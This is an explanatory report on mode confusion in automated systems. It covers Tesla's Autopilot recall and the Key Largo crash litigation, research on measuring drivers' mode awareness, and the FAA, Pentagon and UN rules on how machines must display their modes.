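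The other four parts dealt with driver attention. Tesla made the warnings stricter near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways, monitored drivers more closely just after they engaged Autopilot, and enlarged the attention warning on two models. It also began suspending Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings.

NHTSA doubted that the remedy was enough and opened a new inquiry within five months. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, and five of them involved inadvertent overrides. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

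The share of crashes involving overrides gives a rough check on the part of the remedy aimed at mode confusion. Before the recall, overrides made up 111 of the 467 crashes in NHTSA's three main categories (the third is loss of grip on slippery roads), or 24 per cent, compared with five of 20, or 25 per cent, afterwards. If the single-pull setting had prevented many override crashes, their share should have fallen, unless the other kinds fell by the same proportion. Twenty crashes are too few to prove anything, and NHTSA did not report whether any of the five drivers had turned the setting on.

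By January 2026, nearly 99 per cent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and doesn't show how many owners use the single pull. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly numbers in 2024 but has apparently not published them or announced whether the remedy worked.

The regulator's more recent Tesla investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable system. In March 2026 it moved one, covering about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that typically comes before a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports continuing concern over crashes, poor visibility and whether Tesla's systems warn drivers adequately, though only the last has much to do with modes.

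### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the dark near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Pressing the pedal suspended cruise control, but Autosteer kept steering.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

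Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the facts that both sides accepted before the trial. About 66 seconds before the impact, the car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. It gave no further alert until 1.65 seconds before the impact, when Autopilot shut itself off and displayed another. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency brake activated.

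The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025) reported a dispute at the trial over the last alert. The alert could not have made much difference to McGee. At 62 miles an hour, a car travels about 150 feet in 1.65 seconds, too short a distance for a driver to look up, react and stop.

The earlier alert was correct and came in plenty of time, but it was only visual, and McGee may never have seen it. If he held 62 miles an hour throughout, he drove more than a mile after it appeared, in a car that was steering itself but would not slow down on its own. At San Francisco, too, a pilot stopped the automation from controlling the speed by moving the thrust levers by hand. Unlike the plane's automation, the car's cruise control would have resumed when McGee lifted his foot.

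### What McGee expected

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. He also knew that it would not detect stop signs or stop at them, and that reacting to them was his job. But he expected it to avoid collisions. According to the plaintiffs' account of his testimony, he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle while on Autopilot.

The driver may have overestimated what Autopilot could do even with cruise control fully working, or he may not have realised that his foot had stopped it from braking. The second would be a clear case of mode confusion, and a little evidence supports it. After the crash he told police that he had been "using cruise control", although he had been overriding it for at least a minute. But people speak loosely after a crash, and he may only have meant that he had switched it on.

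Mode confusion does not easily explain why McGee ran the stop sign. He drove that road every week and agreed that the car had stopped at the sign only when he braked. Knowing what Autopilot was doing would not have told him anything new about the junction. He could have seen it from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed, if he had been looking. He ran the sign because he was not paying attention, though a false belief about the car may explain why he thought it safe to look down for so long.

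Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, blamed both complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. She thought McGee had expected the car to make up for his inattention, but conceded that he had not testified to that and that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Some people therefore misunderstood the system, but McGee testified that he did not.

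His record also points to inattention. Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattentive driving. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Cummings thought the suspensions introduced by the 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash. She is probably right that he would have been suspended, but a suspension would have taken Autopilot away from him for careless driving, whatever he believed about its modes.

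The two sides also disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake as well as cruise control. Lawyers with expert witnesses and the car's data still disagreed six years later, so an ordinary driver could hardly have been expected to know which functions were active.

### Tesla's defence and the appeal

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. The judgment against the company was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash because he was speeding and looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. It argued that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

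The plaintiffs had pointed out that the car detected the stop sign and the Tahoe. Tesla answered that this detection came from "shadow mode", a background program that gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. The car's automatic emergency braking reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, as was normal at the time, and the Tahoe was parked off the road and side-on.

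Tesla's argument about braking is strong. A car that brakes against the accelerator could be dangerous if it reacts to something that isn't there, and Tesla found in tests that none of the top-rated 2019 cars would have avoided the crash. Its argument about the design of the override is weaker. Tesla chose to let the car keep steering for more than a minute after cruise control had stopped braking, and marked the change with one silent message. A repeated sound would not have required better sensors or brakes, because the car had already detected the driver's foot on the pedal.

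Tesla also stressed that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. This supports its case that he was in control, but it also shows how little its monitoring measured, since a driver could satisfy it with one hand while reaching for a phone on the floor with the other.

The plaintiffs' other main expert, Alan Moore, told the jury that the crash would not have happened if Tesla had stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. Before the trial, he had accepted that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot. Both may be true in a sense, because Autosteer kept the car on the road while McGee was distracted but did not cause the distraction. Without it, he might have felt the car drift and looked up, or left the road sooner.

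Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In September, the estate and Angulo argued there that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla's latest argument, from November, again blames the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The court has apparently not ruled yet.

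Even if the verdict stands, it will not show whether McGee was confused about the mode. The jury had to decide whether the car was defective or its warnings inadequate, and whether that contributed to the harm. It could have answered yes to both questions while believing that he knew exactly what Autopilot was doing.

### Do tests of mode awareness measure it?

Like the jury, researchers who study drivers in experiments can see what a driver does but not what she believes. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, question how well the usual tests measure mode awareness. Experimenters often infer mode awareness from driving behaviour that suits the active mode, and mode confusion from behaviour that doesn't.

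Inferring mode confusion from behaviour can miss drivers who are confused and count drivers who aren't. A driver who wrongly thinks that Autosteer is off will hold the wheel and watch the road. She should do the same when it is on, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her mistake. A driver who knows that he has to supervise the car but reaches for his phone anyway will appear confused, although he isn't. McGee might well have been counted as confused from his behaviour alone.

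*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* also distinguishes mode confusion from mode error. Driving data can reveal the error but not the confusion, and the obvious way to detect confusion is to ask drivers. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, lists a Mode Confusion Questionnaire in a report on automated driving. However, asking drivers during the drive prompts them to check the display, and asking afterwards relies on their memory.

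*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes an experiment on a public highway that combined several of these methods. Sixteen people drove a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, in which a hidden person simulates the automation. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver can stop watching the road until the car asks him to take over. The participants thought aloud as they drove and gave long interviews afterwards.

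Kim and colleagues studied sixteen drivers who thought aloud, and found that they made errors when moving between modes. This is plausible, because drivers may feel little difference when a car changes from Level 3 to Level 2, even though they must start watching the road again. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary traffic, but thinking aloud gives some evidence of what the drivers believed, which a recording of their steering would not.

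Researchers still haven't agreed on how to measure mode awareness in drivers. Plum and Shi were still reviewing the definitions and measures in April 2026, in *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving*. Until researchers settle on some, the percentages of "confused" drivers from different experiments may not be comparable.

How long drivers take to notice a silent shutdown is just as uncertain. The Tesla crashes can't be used to estimate this, because drivers who noticed soon enough to correct the steering didn't crash, and NHTSA counted only crashes. The crashes do show how little time drivers can have, since most of the override crashes that NHTSA studied closely were over within five seconds. Airline pilots in simulators often failed to look at the mode display within ten seconds of a change.

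A better dashboard display can help only to a limited extent, because a driver reading it is not watching the road. Cockpit designers can put mode information next to the airspeed, where pilots already look. For drivers, a sound, a vibration in the wheel or a change in speed seems more promising. Tesla's single-pull setting uses a change in speed. NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had tested that design on people and how many crashes it expected to prevent. The answers would also be useful to other manufacturers.

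### Drivers compared with pilots

Drivers have fewer modes to learn than pilots. A typical airliner has about 25, while Autopilot's two functions combine in only a few ways. But airlines train pilots on each type of aircraft and test them regularly, whereas a Tesla owner could start using Autosteer after enabling it on the touchscreen while parked. McGee said he got his ideas about Autopilot from information on the car and probably from online videos, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. The manual has several pages of warnings, which Tesla says he did not read.

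The crews at Nagoya and San Francisco were trained and still crashed, so more training would not necessarily have prevented McGee's crash. Drivers also have no copilot to call out mode changes. The Amsterdam crew had about 100 seconds between the mode change and the stall warning, but a car that stops steering may leave its lane almost at once.

The car can also change after the driver has learned how it works. Tesla delivered the recall remedy as an over-the-air update that owners could install at home. It added a setting that determines whether cruise control stays on after the driver tugs the wheel. An airline would normally tell its pilots about such a change before they flew the aircraft again.

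## Rules that require a machine to show its mode

Regulators have written rules on what airliners, weapons and cars must show their operators. The rules differ a good deal in how exact they are and who checks compliance.

| Rules | Who checks | When and how | Machines already in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliner rules, sections 25.1329 and 25.1302 | The FAA | Before it approves a new design or a modification. It agrees with the manufacturer on what evidence to accept. | Unaffected, unless somebody modifies the equipment or the FAA orders a change |
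| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | The armed service that owns the weapon, and three senior officials for some autonomous weapons | Tests before the weapon enters service, and more tests after changes | The rules on use and training apply. The senior review is for new or substantially changed weapons. |
| United Nations Regulations 157 and 171 | A national approval authority, usually with a testing organisation | Before the manufacturer sells the model, through documents and driving tests | Generally unaffected, unless a change needs a new approval |

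None of these rules sets a pass mark, such as the share of trained operators who must notice a mode change. A regulator could write one. Researchers have already measured this share among Boeing 747-400 pilots by showing them false modes.

### What an airliner must display

Section 25.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight guidance system*, covers autopilots, automatic thrust and flight directors. It requires that the crew have an indication of the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". A reversion is a change the system makes when it can't stay in its current mode, as when a 737 stops holding the selected rate of climb to protect its airspeed. Both pilots must be able to see the indications in any light they can expect.

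The position of a selector switch does not count as showing the mode. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight director systems* (1977) contained this rule before any of the accidents described so far happened. The regulations don't give a reason, but it is probably that a switch shows only what somebody last asked for. It stays where it is when the system changes mode by itself, and if the connection is faulty, it can move without the mode changing. In the car that surprised Asaf Degani, the switches were in the same position whether or not the cruise control was waiting to resume.

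The 1977 rule required only an indication of the current mode. The present rule, which dates from 2006, also requires indications of armed modes, transitions and reversions, which matter most for indirect mode changes.

Section 25.1302 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, adopted in 2013, is broader and vaguer. Equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way, and pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect. This last requirement does not cover reckless or malicious acts, or lapses in hand-flying skill.

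A manufacturer has to persuade the FAA that its design meets these requirements. The FAA's guide to doing so, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), recommends listing every feature the crew interacts with and the tasks it serves, then rating each feature for novelty, complexity and how much it depends on other systems. Features with higher ratings need stronger evidence. One of the guide's examples of complexity is a knob with several control modes, like the one in front of the captain at Strasbourg.

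Rating features by novelty can miss features that engineers know well but pilots' instructors may not. The 777's autothrottle logic had a long service record by 2013, and a manufacturer reusing it could fairly have called it familiar, but some of Asiana's instructors were not familiar with it. The FAA still wants evidence for less novel features, but less of it. The guide also lets manufacturers assume that the crew is trained on the equipment, so a confusing feature can pass because of training that an airline later leaves out.

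### Nagoya under today's rules

The display requirement would have done little to help the crew at Nagoya, who knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode. It would have made the designers keep the words GO AROUND on the display while any part of the mode stayed active, but the crew apparently never reached the point where the words disappeared.

A different paragraph of section 25.1329 would probably have saved the aircraft. It forbids an autopilot to create a potential hazard when the pilots push or pull against it. An autopilot that trims against the pilot's push clearly breaches this rule, which protects the crew whatever mode they believe the autopilot is in.

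It is less clear that the equivalent paragraph for automatic thrust would have helped at Amsterdam. The autothrottle there pulled the thrust levers back to idle after the first officer had apparently let go, and a manufacturer could argue that nobody was overriding it by then. Both displays showed the mode, "RETARD", as the rule requires.

A requirement about speed fits the Amsterdam and San Francisco crashes better. It requires the aircraft to have some means of avoiding excursions too far outside its normal speed range while the flight guidance system is in use. The autothrottle was in use in both crashes. The rule might not have forced a redesign, because it leaves the choice of means open. A manufacturer might offer an alert instead of automatic thrust, and the FAA had already accepted much the same reasoning on the Boeing 787.

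### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version seems to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, but officials were still revising the directive after UN talks in Geneva that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Washington Post. No new version appears to have come out by December.

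The 2023 text requires "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. "Status" is less specific than the airliner rule, which lists armed modes and automatic changes separately. But the directive does give one good example: the controls should make clear which actions the operators have to perform and which the system will.

A Patriot screen that followed this example might have read "AUTOMATIC: will fire when launcher is ready". That message would have helped the tactical director in 2003 if he had seen it, but he sat in a different van from the battery crews. The directive requires a display that trained operators can understand, and it defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system. An officer who gives orders to other vans may not count. If not, the Army could have complied with the directive by putting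 the message only on the battery consoles, which would have left the director no better informed.

The testing requirements come closer to addressing mode confusion. After a software change, testers must identify any new "operating states" and, if the Pentagon's testing office directs it, test how the weapon behaves in each. If the change alters the possible transitions between states, they may have to test the whole weapon again. This loosely resembles John Rushby's search through the states of the MD-88 autopilot.

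But in 2003 the dangerous arrangement came from an order and involved no new software. About ten days before the shootdown, commanders started using a combination of settings that Patriot already allowed. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more tests, and a very alert test organisation might have caught the new practice that way within those ten days.

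Patriot might also have escaped the directive's strictest check. A weapon with both automatic and semi-automatic modes normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before it enters service. At the second stage, they must verify that its controls are understandable. The Department of Defense exempts supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. This exemption most obviously covers missile defence, though a battery covering an advancing division doesn't quite fit the phrase "static defense of installations". Exempt weapons must still meet the display and testing requirements, but the service that wants the weapon checks compliance itself. After the 2006 Patriot tests, the Army's request to release software omitted most of the problems.

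Oversight may be thin elsewhere too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are a 2021 memo that is not part of the directive.

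The next version could be weaker. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed update would shorten testing and put American and allied troops at risk. Adevărul reports that in Geneva, the United States and Russia removed from a draft international text a requirement that autonomous weapons work predictably and safely. US law already requires the equipment in an airliner's cockpit to behave predictably.

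### The UN rules for cars

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, and Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The United States applies neither regulation. Instead, American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA investigates suspected problems.

Regulation 157 is more specific than Regulation 171. While the system is active, the car must show a dedicated signal, part of which the driver can easily notice out of the corner of the eye. When the system switches off, the signal goes out, and the car must also make a sound unless it has already sounded a request to take over. Under Regulation 171, the car must show the system's status and manufacturers must avoid mode confusion with the car's other systems, but the approval authority decides how much confusion is acceptable.

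Regulation 157 also contains two requirements that don't depend on the driver noticing anything. The force needed to override the steering must be high enough to prevent accidental overrides. When the system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to another function that continuously controls speed or steering, except that steering support may fade out briefly.

In the Tesla crashes where drivers accidentally cancelled Autosteer, the second requirement would have turned off cruise control too. The car would have slowed, as it does with Tesla's optional single-pull setting, which would probably have helped more than a better symbol on the screen. But the rule is for Level 3 systems, so even in Europe it would not apply to a car like McGee's.

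### Better displays or fewer modes?

A mode label can satisfy section 25.1329 and still be useless to the person reading it, as VNAV ALT was to nine of the 747-400 pilots.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) sets a higher standard. One of its fourteen design heuristics, or rules of thumb, is that a display should convey the current mode, how the system works in that mode, what its goals are and what would make it change. The display would have had to show those nine pilots that the aircraft would hold its altitude past the planned descent point. Another heuristic is that users should be able to find out which data the automation has and how it uses them. At Amsterdam, that would have meant showing that the autothrottle took its height reading from the left altimeter.

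Jalaeian and colleagues drew the heuristics from a review of 120 articles and revised them twice. Eight practitioners tried the first version on five designs, and 13 others each used the next version to rate two technologies. These trials are decent evidence that designers can apply the heuristics, but they don't show that people make fewer mode errors with a machine that scores well.

The heuristic is also hard to follow on a machine with many modes. Pilots glance at the mode display too briefly to read a goal and a list of exit conditions. One reason to have fewer modes is that it allows better displays, because a system with seven modes can describe each one properly.

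None of the three sets of rules limits the number of modes or requires a manufacturer to justify a new one. That may be wise, since most modes, even HOLD, have a purpose. A limit would also tempt designers to give different behaviours the same label, which is worse than having too many labels.

### Machines that give way

The other approach is to let the operator's manual input override the automation. Jalaeian and colleagues also include this, in a heuristic that users must always be able to take full control. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

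The US helicopter rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that one pilot can overpower the autopilot "to allow control of the rotorcraft". The reference to control is essential because overpowering the autopilot may not be enough. The first officer at Nagoya overpowered the autopilot's elevator motor without gaining control of the aircraft.

Yielding to manual input has its own risks. Sometimes the person makes the mistake, as on Atlas Air 3591, where the first officer pushed a sound aircraft into a dive. Autosteer yielded so easily that drivers switched it off by accident. Display rules are therefore useful because a machine that yields needs to show clearly that it has done so.

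Section 25.1329 requires that each pilot get a warning they can both see and hear when an autopilot disengages, and a caution, a less urgent alert, when automatic thrust disengages. At San Francisco, the autothrottle in HOLD was still engaged but no longer controlling anything, so the wording would not have required a caution. The FAA could fix this by requiring the caution whenever automatic thrust stops controlling the engines, whatever the manufacturer calls that state. The rule could exempt times when the autopilot is holding the speed, so that the caution doesn't sound in every normal descent.
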